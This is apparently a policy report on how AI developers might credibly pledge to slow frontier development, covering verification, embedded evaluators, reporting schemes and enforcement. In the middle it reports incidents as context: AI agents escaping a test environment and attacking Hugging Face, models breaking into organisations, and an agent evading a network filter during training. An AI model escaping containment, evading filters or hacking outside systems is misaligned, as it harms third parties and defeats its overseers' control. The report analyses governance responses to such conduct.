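Something similar happened with nuclear missiles. In the late 1950s American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the autumn of 1961 American intelligence had concluded that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers, but the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

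How far this objection applies to AI depends on the payoffs. In the easier game, a speech that lowers each developer's confidence from 70 to 60 per cent is enough to start a race that neither wanted. In the harder game, they would race anyway, and a developer that ignored the race would end up with nothing. Drafters can acknowledge competition without claiming that only one company can win. That claim may well be false, and Askell and colleagues cite research in which late entrants to a market often did better than the first.

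### Costly signals, conditions and thresholds

A promise reveals little about a developer's intentions if a developer that plans to race would make it just as readily. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure its adversaries about powerful AI, and both of its methods could also work for companies. One is a costly signal, such as a large bank deposit that a company forfeits if an arbitrator finds that it broke the pledge. A company that plans to keep the pledge gives up only the use of the money for a time, while one that plans to race expects to lose the deposit. A deposit of 4, with a detection rate above 1/2, would supply the whole penalty that the harder game needs.

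The other method is a foreclosure guarantee, which makes the promise difficult or impossible to break. A company that leased its spare chips to universities for two years could not use them for a secret training run.

At present, companies' spending signals that they plan to keep racing. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic entered into computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026, much of it committed years ahead. A rival could reasonably doubt that a company with such large obligations intends to slow down.

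A conditional commitment takes effect only if specified others make or keep the same promise. Suppose one developer promises to be careful from 1 March if its rival signs by then. If the rival refuses, the first developer races and gets 2 instead of 0, so it can make the offer without trusting anyone. The condition does not protect it against a rival that signs and then cheats.

Rivals also need to know when the condition has been met. In 2018 OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. By AGI it meant AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. But no competitor could rely on the promise, because OpenAI would decide which projects had compatible values.

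Conditions can also release a company from its duties, as in the clause on less careful competitors in OpenAI's 2025 safety framework. If all six signatories had such a clause, one careless outsider could free them all. It would be safer for a neutral body to confirm the breach before the others could suspend the affected clause, and only that clause, for a fixed time. Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness can stop a misunderstanding from starting a spiral of distrust.

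A leader can reduce the risk of being overtaken by limiting how long it pauses alone. In the main scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the follower takes 12 months to overtake a leader that pauses alone. That figure depends on how quickly the follower is assumed to catch up, but a leader with a similar margin could pause for two months while it invited others to join.

Companies may still wait for each other to sign first. Many treaties deal with this through an entry-into-force threshold, so nobody's duties begin until enough parties have joined. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 countries to ratify it, including enough industrialised countries to account for at least 55 per cent of the industrialised group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused, the treaty depended on Russia's ratification, and it took effect only in 2005, more than seven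 years after its adoption. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests requires 44 named countries to ratify it and is still not in force.

An AI pledge could take effect once five of six named developers had signed, or once the signatories controlled 80 per cent of the computing used for frontier models. A high threshold reassures the companies that sign early but gives those that hold out more bargaining power. Requiring all six would let any one of them block the pledge.

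Lawyers will also ask whether the agreement breaks competition law, as Republicans argued the banks' climate alliance did. Askell and colleagues stress that companies can cooperate on safety while competing on research. A common testing standard fits that description more easily than a joint limit on development speed.

### How outsiders could detect a breach

Records of computing use are the obvious starting point, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a full record of each training run, and inspectors would check that snapshots from a random sample of chips matched that record. If a company used 2 per cent of its chips for a secret run, inspectors who sampled 100 chips would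 have an 87 per cent chance of picking at least one chip used for that run. But sampling would not detect a run on chips the company had never declared.

The total amount of computing also doesn't show what it is used for. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines several rules for slowing a developer down, including one that would reserve at least 70 per cent of computing for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research. Inspectors would have to establish what the chips were doing and whether work labelled as safety research deserved the label. Some research makes models both safer and more capable, so honest people could disagree about whether it counts.

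Evaluators who work inside a company can see models that the public cannot, so a company that breaks its pledge has less time to build a hidden lead. Companies can arrange this now, without new technology. But evaluators may see only what the company chooses to show them, and they depend on its goodwill for access. A pledge could reduce both problems by listing the records evaluators may demand and fixing the length of their contract.

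Incident reports are also available now. California's SB 53 generally gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. These reports show failures of control but little about speed. A company that looks hard for problems will also report more, so an inspector should be somewhat suspicious of a company that reports nothing, especially if outsiders have found incidents involving its models.

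Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has kept out of its records. If 200 employees know about a secret training run and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. With a team of ten, it falls to 5 per cent. Legal protection and a trusted person to contact could make each employee more willing to report, but a company that was careful about cheating would keep the team small and choose loyal members.

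Researchers who study verification are hopeful about its long-term prospects but cautious about what it can do now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on 18 expert interviews and judges methods by their effectiveness, false alarms, confidentiality, security, speed of set-up and cost. It describes six layers of checks. Some use security features inside chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, including whistleblowers. Engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the hardware.

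Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. *Who Can Say No?* notes that the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1987 that let each country's inspectors onto the other's missile sites. Inspectors also watched the gates of one missile factory in each country. A missile is too big to leave a factory unnoticed, but an employee could carry a copy of an AI model out on a few disks, so inspectors of AI companies would do better to count chips and measure electricity than to watch the gates.

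Existing methods are enough to check a promise to give evaluators 30 days' access before each release. A limit on how fast a company does research inside its own data centres would be much harder to check, because doing so would require on-site inspectors, a reliable count of chips, and agreed rules on which research counts towards the limit.

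## Offering a credible alternative to the race

A company that agrees to slow down must still decide what to do with its thousands of staff and many chips. A declaration that only calls for delay gives no guidance on this. Researchers have proposed several positive goals that a declaration could adopt.

### What developers could build instead

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants developers to build tools that people can control. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and high intelligence in one system. Under his proposal, developers would not combine all three, but they would keep building systems with one or two of these properties, such as AlphaFold, which is extremely good at predicting the shapes of proteins but has no other skills and does not act on its own. Aguirre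 would enforce this with legal limits on the computing used to train and run a model. He would also make anyone who built a system with all three properties liable for the harm it did, however careful they had been.

The weakest point is the boundary between a tool and an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself. A customer can turn a model that answers questions into an agent by writing a short program that runs each answer as a command and returns the result to the model. Customers also want agents, because they would usually rather pay for finished work than for advice. Limits on computing power do not depend on this boundary, but lawmakers would have to keep lowering them as training becomes more efficient.

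In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a different kind of system that would have no goals of its own. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. One part of the system would generate theories to explain what people have observed, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Developers could use it for research or as a guard for AI agents. As a guard, it would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and the action would go ahead only if that chance was below a set limit.

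Scientist AI was a research plan in 2025, and it is uncertain whether such a system could match the abilities of commercial agents. A Scientist AI used as a guard would also need a very strict limit on the risk it allows per action. If it allowed a risk of up to one in 10,000 and agents took a million actions a day, it could let through 100 harmful actions a day. A company that used a Scientist AI only as a guard could also keep racing to build the agents.

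Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued in 2023 for speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. AI developers would work on finding and fixing software flaws, proving mathematically that critical programs do what they should, and detecting disease outbreaks early. But criminals can use the same models to find flaws in a hospital's software, and the hospital may take months to install a fix. In January 2025 Buterin accepted that defence might not be enough. He suggested giving governments a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency.

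The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson want AI that makes workers more capable instead of replacing them. In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), they recommend that governments fund research on such systems and tax labour and machines more equally. One such system might help a nurse make decisions that now have to wait for a doctor. There is some evidence that such tools work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of about 5,000 customer-support workers by 14 per cent on average, and that of novices by about a third.

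But the developer doesn't decide how the buyer uses the improvement. If the number of customers with problems stays the same, a company whose workers are 14 per cent more productive can dismiss about 12 per cent of them. The proposal also does little about catastrophic risks, which it was not designed to address.

Finally, governments could share the research. The usual model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that 12 European countries founded in 1954. In the ambitious version, a joint laboratory would build the most capable models and companies would stop trying to. A more modest version would share only research on testing and controlling models. But CERN's members had no product to sell, whereas a frontier model would be worth a fortune and might give its owner a military advantage. Rivals can evidently do research together, since the United States, Russia and China are all members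 of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. But ITER has been slow. Its members signed their agreement in 2006, and the organisers now expect research to begin in 2034.

Companies could most easily sign up to Buterin's goal or the economists' goal, because they could pursue either alongside their existing work. For the same reason, neither would slow the race much.

### What the appeals to slow down achieved

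More than 30,000 people eventually signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, but no major developer paused. Elon Musk, who signed it, launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, a call the Pro-Human AI Declaration later repeated. More than 100,000 people signed the statement, including the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Governments left the ban out of the New Delhi Declaration, the Call for Control and the Paris Call.

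The next appeal came from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers, who published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. Its central claim was that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (Reece, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed it, and that the company endorsed it. The letter called for the ability to slow down later, so a chief executive could sign it without delaying anything.

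Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was an incident in July, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he feared that a more capable group of agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months, and he thought that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger.

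His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments. These would range from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, which Amodei considers unlikely.

Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, which lets outsiders check what the company does but does not slow it down. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also supported the call, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new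 capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to make these measures law. Developers would have to assess risks before training a model and before using it internally, and a regulator could block a release, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this rule. A few hours after the essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human ability.

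### Whether the outside evaluators are in place

Anthropic has hosted outside evaluators since October 2026. Six employees of METR, the testing organisation, have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto their findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

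Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Accenture, a consulting firm, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay for its evaluation work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts these ties with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

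Even METR's team may be too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, and he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that those supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot fine it or stop a release.

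OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November:

| Evaluator | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, where a model learns by trial and error |
| Transluce | Examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
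| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, these evaluators do not have an employee's access. They cannot read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. The projects are short (four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce), and none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the arrangement a retreat from Altman's promise. They are not neutral, but the published terms support their criticism.

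Altman's promise may not be the only reason for these agreements. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said they supported its commitments under the White House Accord, and that California had just sued the company over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Still, Amodei's appeal led another company to make a specific promise within hours, which none of the earlier appeals had done. Hassabis and Musk also supported him, but no embedded evaluators have been reported at Google or xAI.

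### What led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause

Both companies stopped or delayed some of their work in 2026.

| Company and date | What it held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | Its Mythos model | Neither the employees' letter nor Amodei's essays had appeared |
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking |
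| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber-security tests and some higher-risk training | The discovery that its models had broken into three organisations |
| OpenAI, September | Training and other work in which its most capable models used tools | An agent had evaded a network filter during training |
| Anthropic, November to January | Initial training of its next flagship model, for at least six weeks | Amodei's first essay |

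The incidents explain OpenAI's pauses much better than the appeals do. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, also describes the August pause as part of the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. The September pause came less than two weeks after Altman endorsed Amodei's essay, so its timing would fit either explanation. But OpenAI cited the agent that evaded the filter on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. The employees' letter may have made it easier for staff to argue for a pause, though outsiders would find that influence hard to detect.

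Anthropic's latest delay is the best candidate for a pause that followed an appeal. Amodei said the company wanted better security and alignment first, and that no safety incident had caused the delay. More than 100 employees are moving to safety, security and related work, joining dozens who have already moved. Smaller-scale research continues, however. The appeal also came from the company's own chief executive, so the delay is not evidence that an appeal can persuade a rival.

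In *Same Song, New Ticker*, Tech Trenches doubts that the delay means much. Anthropic had already disclosed it on 26 October in the prospectus for its public share sale, giving protection against theft of the model as the reason. The essay appeared 11 days after the shares began trading. Tech Trenches adds that outsiders saw neither the original date nor the schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. The prospectus is fairly good evidence that the delay is real, because misleading investors is illegal. METR's staff could also confirm the new starting date if Anthropic let them publish it.

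### The objections to slowing down

The usual objection is that if American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, the Chinese government could end up with the most powerful AI. Amodei takes this seriously. He wants democracies to keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, and he supports tighter limits on chip exports to China. But he also wants China's cooperation, and these two aims conflict. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance.

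*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, applies Roussel and colleagues' model to this conflict. In the model, the trailing state stops trying to overtake when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting off its chips does not have the same effect. Yet Amodei wrote three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing incident information with Beijing.

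He replies that the United States is far enough ahead that it can take reasonable precautions. That is persuasive for a six-week delay if the lead is several months. A two-year slowdown would need China's agreement or a much larger lead.

The American government is a more immediate obstacle. Trump answered Amodei's September essay by calling fear of AI a "hoax" and saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Without the federal government's support, there can be no treaty, and companies would have no protection if they agreed to limit the pace of AI development. Supporters of a slowdown can only reply that some measures don't need federal approval. Anthropic gave METR access without asking anyone's permission, and California and New York have passed their own laws.

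Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. His position is reasonable, because a company knows its own model best and a general slowdown would also hold up companies that have found no problems. The pauses in the table partly support him, since no agreement or law forced them. But OpenAI's August pause came after its agents had attacked another company, and a developer that waits for its own evidence of a problem may find it only after its model has harmed others. A developer that pauses alone also gives its rivals time to catch up.

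Competition law limits what companies can agree. Holland & Knight warns that a joint promise to slow down could count as an illegal agreement to restrict output or innovation. Past cases give courts and governments good reason to be suspicious of such promises. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for conspiring to delay equipment that reduced exhaust pollution, and the carmakers settled. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that public safety justified its ban on competitive bidding. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that an existing law on joint research gives companies only partial protection, so Amodei has asked for a waiver that would let rivals discuss limits. Congress could avoid the problem by imposing the same limit on every company. A company acting alone can also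 admit evaluators or delay a model without breaking competition law.

Other critics think the leading companies want to shut out their rivals. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only large, established companies could afford to comply with heavy rules, and that Anthropic would benefit. It adds that METR receives money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition is dangerous but thinks the companies cannot be trusted to restrain themselves, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation because it protects them from competitors, a point Trump overlooked when he asked when an industry had ever sought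 regulation that would bankrupt it.

Lawmakers can partly address this by exempting small developers, as California did when it limited most of SB 53's duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. That does not help a large company in third place, because a common limit on the pace of development would make it harder to overtake the leaders. But a rule is not wrong just because a company stands to gain from it, and Karpf's objection is an argument for having a government set the limit.

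Slowing AI development would also delay treatments that could save lives. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, far too optimistically, that AI will one day prevent every death, and that a six-month slowdown postpones that day by six months. About 30 million more people would then die. With roughly 8 billion people alive, the slowdown would have to reduce the risk of human extinction by about 0.4 percentage points to offset those deaths. A much smaller reduction would be enough under more realistic hopes for medicine, and people can keep using existing models for medical research while developers delay new ones. However, anyone who thinks the risk is close to zero, or who expects developers to waste the extra time, has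 reason to see only harm in a slowdown.

### A test of credibility

These results, together with the record of earlier pledges, suggest five questions to ask about any proposed alternative.

- Is the goal attractive to the people who would have to change? Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. According to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.
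- Can each party take a first step alone? Altman matched a promise that Anthropic had already made, whereas nobody responded to the 2023 letter by pausing.
- Do the costly steps depend on what others do? Anthropic abandoned its unconditional promise to pause because its competitors had made no such promise. The condition also has to be achievable. In June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did, and Tech Trenches objected that at least one of them never would.
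- Can outsiders check each step?
- What happens to those who refuse to sign?

The table applies these questions to Amodei's plan and to Aguirre's controllable tools.

| Question | Amodei's pacing plan | Aguirre's controllable tools |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive goal | Fairly, because companies keep their products and release new ones somewhat later | For the public, perhaps, but companies would give up their most capable agents |
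| First step alone | Yes, admitting evaluators | Possible, but a company would lose sales to rivals that still offered such agents |
| Later steps conditional | Yes, but the plan does not say how many companies must join | Mostly replaced by laws that bind everyone |
| Outside checks | Partly in place at Anthropic, weaker at OpenAI | Inspectors could estimate computing, but autonomy is harder to measure |
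| Answer for those who refuse | Federal law for American companies, export controls for China | Legal limits and liability, which also need other countries to act |

Amodei's plan does better because it has a cheap first step, and two companies have started to take it. Its main gap is between admitting evaluators and limiting speed, because nothing specifies when the first leads to the second. Aguirre offers a clearer destination and a stronger answer to companies that refuse, but very little that a developer could afford to do before legislators act. A declaration could use his goal to guide research spending and a conditional clause to fill the gap in Amodei's plan:

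> Each signatory will give an independent evaluator employee-level access by 1 June 2027. Once five of the six named developers have done so, and the US government has confirmed that the arrangement is lawful, every signatory will wait 60 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. The evaluators will publish the start and end dates of each waiting period. A neutral body may suspend the waiting period for up to six months if it finds that a developer outside the agreement is about to overtake the signatories.

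This agreement could go ahead without Meta. To sign it, OpenAI would have to give its evaluators more access than they have now. The clause about being overtaken would probably cause the longest argument, because each company would want to use its own estimate of how close the Chinese developers are.

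## Following up after the launch

When the Dumfries House Principles appeared, James Arroyo of the Ditchley Foundation said it was "the beginning not the end of the AI story", Gibson reports. He added that the foundation would keep supporting international efforts with a range of partners. Accounts of the launch mention no annual report, scoring or date for a review, and such follow-up work needs funding.

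| Part of the follow-up | Main cost | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat with its own money | Salaries, and a funder who will put up with awkward findings | The staff all have other jobs |
| Reporting calendar | Staff time at each signatory | Reports are late and nobody says so |
| Published evidence | Removing secrets, and some embarrassment | Reports describe policies but give no dates or results |
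| Outside scoring | Experts' time, and arguments with low scorers | Companies stop answering, or everyone scores well |
| Complaints route | Investigators and legal advice | Nobody complains, or complaints change nothing |
| Revision | Reopening old arguments | The text goes out of date, or each version asks for less |
| Suspension and exit rules | Losing famous names | Companies that broke the pledge stay on the list |

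A secretariat of three staff and a part-time lawyer might cost £500,000 a year, or about £83,000 from each of six signatories, which companies of this size could easily afford. Keeping it independent is harder, because a secretariat that relies on annual fees loses income whenever it expels a member. Signatories could pay for three years in advance, or a foundation with no stake in AI could pay instead.

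### The Hiroshima reports

Most experience with voluntary reporting on AI comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began under Japan's presidency in 2023. It produced a code of conduct that encourages developers to take 11 actions, such as identifying risks and marking AI-generated content. The OECD launched a framework for reporting on the code in February 2025 and published the first organisations' reports that spring.

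Organisations in the first round answered 39 questions in seven sections, covering risks, security, information for users, internal governance, labelling of AI content, safety research and benefits to society. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) counts 24 reports by late November 2025, including nine from Japan and seven from the United States. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* counts 25. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and a preparatory school in South Korea submitted reports, but Meta, xAI and Mistral did not. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the framework submitted one.

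Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed others. They found most of the answers too general to verify. Companies rarely distinguished what they already did from what they planned, and they described safety tests without giving results such as error rates. The reports were also hard to compare because 13 covered the whole organisation, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one focused on models. They differed in length too, with Microsoft writing 60 pages and Anthropic ten. Some of the developers under the most public scrutiny mainly linked to documents on their own websites, which they can edit later. These problems came partly from the questions, many of which asked whether a company did something, not how.

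Several companies told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and had improved communication between engineers, lawyers and executives. They also strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, according to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, because it could penalise honesty. This worry is fair, since a company that admits its filter misses 8 per cent of dangerous requests looks worse than one that says only that it has a filter. Scorers can address this by giving credit for publishing a result, good or bad, and none for an unsupported claim.

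In May 2026 the OECD released a second version, with more structured questions and separate tracks for those who develop models, build applications or use them. More than 50 organisations promised to complete it. The list the OECD (2026) published included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, but not Anthropic, Meta or xAI. The next review will draw on reports submitted by 1 September 2026, and anyone can then compare the list of promises with the reports that arrived.

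The new version still has a large gap. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) points out that the form has no questions about which AI risks an organisation faces or which safeguard deals with which risk. A company could complete it without naming any of its own risks.

Their study also suggests what companies leave out when they choose what to disclose. The researchers read public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among the top 100, 32 per cent acknowledged no AI risk, and almost none acknowledged that racing to deploy AI could compromise safety. Of the general-purpose developers in the sample, 85 per cent mentioned discrimination but only 15 per cent mentioned misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The sample excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was publicly listed at the time. Drafters who want companies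 to disclose how quickly they are deploying AI will probably have to ask for that specifically.

Reporting can change conduct when it is compulsory. After Britain required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European competitors, according to research that Saeri and colleagues cite. A convener cannot compel anybody to report, so voluntary reports will probably have less effect.

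### The AI Safety Index and its campaigning publisher

An outside group can grade the companies without their consent. The Future of Life Institute does this twice a year, and its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the fourth edition. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the areas they knew about. The overall grade is the unweighted average of the six area grades.

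Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems. Anthropic's overall grade is higher mainly because it earned a B for governance and a B+ for sharing information.

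The institute acknowledges that it relies mostly on public information and cannot verify what companies say about themselves. Five of the nine companies completed its survey. xAI, which had answered in earlier rounds, did not. A scheme that relies on voluntary cooperation can quickly lose its evidence, and the companies with the worst grades have the least reason to cooperate.

The usual objection is that the institute campaigns on the subject it grades. It organised the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) reports that it also paid for an $8 million advertising campaign for AI regulation in the United States. The 37 indicators include whether a company has endorsed the institute's own statement and whether it answered the institute's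 survey.

These two indicators can't have affected the grades much. They are two of the ten indicators in one of six areas. Reviewers choose their own weights, but if they weighted all ten equally, these two would make up about 3 per cent of the overall grade. Z.ai got a D for sharing information even though its chief executive signed the statement and the company answered the survey, while Anthropic got a B+ without its leaders signing.

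The choice of areas matters more. Existential safety counts for a sixth of the grade, although the institute accepts that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly cover it. An executive who thinks human extinction is very unlikely could call that a penalty for holding the wrong opinion. At least one reviewer, Sneha Revanur, also runs a group that advocates AI regulation. The institute publishes its evidence but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether reviewers who campaign graded more harshly. It could release the individual grades without names, or ask a non-campaigning body to grade the same evidence.

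The institute wants the Index to create reputational pressure for higher standards, but there is little sign yet that it has. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework, but legal deadlines in Europe and the United States were also approaching. The Index also records that, over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped promises to pause.

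### Removing members and hearing complaints

The UN Global Compact, which Kofi Annan launched in 2000, is the largest test of a rule for removing members. More than 20,000 companies have promised to follow its ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and each must publish a yearly progress report. The Compact's staff publicly mark companies that miss the deadline and remove those that still do not report. They have removed thousands. They do not check whether the reports are true, although they can ask a company to respond to serious allegations.

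Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash's *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (2015) covers nearly 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010. Members of the UN Global Compact did worse than non-members on human rights and environmental problems that were expensive to fix, and improved only on more superficial ones. The researchers blame the lack of monitoring and enforcement. A company could keep its place for ten years by posting a document every year. As with Responsible Care, companies that expected criticism may have been keener to join, so the study is stronger evidence that membership did not help than that it did harm.

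A suspension rule for an AI declaration should cover signatories that break their promises as well as those that fail to report. The rule also needs a way to establish that a promise was broken, such as a complaints process.

The OECD has run such a complaints process since 2000 for its guidelines for multinational companies, which are not binding on the companies. Every government that adheres to the guidelines must have an office called a National Contact Point. A trade union or a village beside a mine can complain to this office, which offers mediation and publishes a statement at the end but cannot fine anybody. The OECD's *2025 Annual Report on NCP Activity* (2026) records that cases passed 500 in total and later exceeded 100 in a single year. It adds that after governments revised the guidelines to include a chapter on human rights, complainants soon cited that chapter more than any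 other. Their quick use of the new text is a good argument for revising a declaration.

Results for complainants have been poor. OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, looked at 250 complaints in 2015 and found that about 1 per cent had directly improved conditions for the people affected. Many of the offices had few staff, and companies could simply refuse to take part. Canada partly addressed such refusals that same year by withdrawing its trade support abroad from the mining company China Gold International, which had refused to take part. This penalty is still far weaker than the arbitration that unions could use under the Bangladesh Accord.

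### When breaking a promise becomes deception

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gets its power over deceptive promises from section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a customer acting reasonably and concerns something likely to affect that customer's choice. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

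The FTC has used this power to enforce a voluntary set of principles. From 2000, American companies could join the Safe Harbor scheme by publicly declaring that they followed certain privacy principles when they handled Europeans' data. In 2011 the FTC alleged that Google had made this declaration and then broken the principles when it launched Buzz, a social network that used information from people's Gmail accounts. Google settled and accepted outside privacy audits for 20 years. The following year it paid $22.5 million over a separate matter in which, the FTC said, it had violated the settlement.

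An AI pledge could follow the same path. Suppose a developer tells hospitals that an outside evaluator gets 30 days with every model before release, then sells them a model that the evaluator had for only 21. The statement was false, and a hospital that knew this might well have bought something else. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception like this, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates that order.

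The law is poorly suited to enforcing a promise about pace, because customers waiting for a better model are not obviously misled in a way that harms them when it arrives early. A company can also avoid most of the legal risk by announcing a policy change before acting on it, as Google and Anthropic did with their promises.

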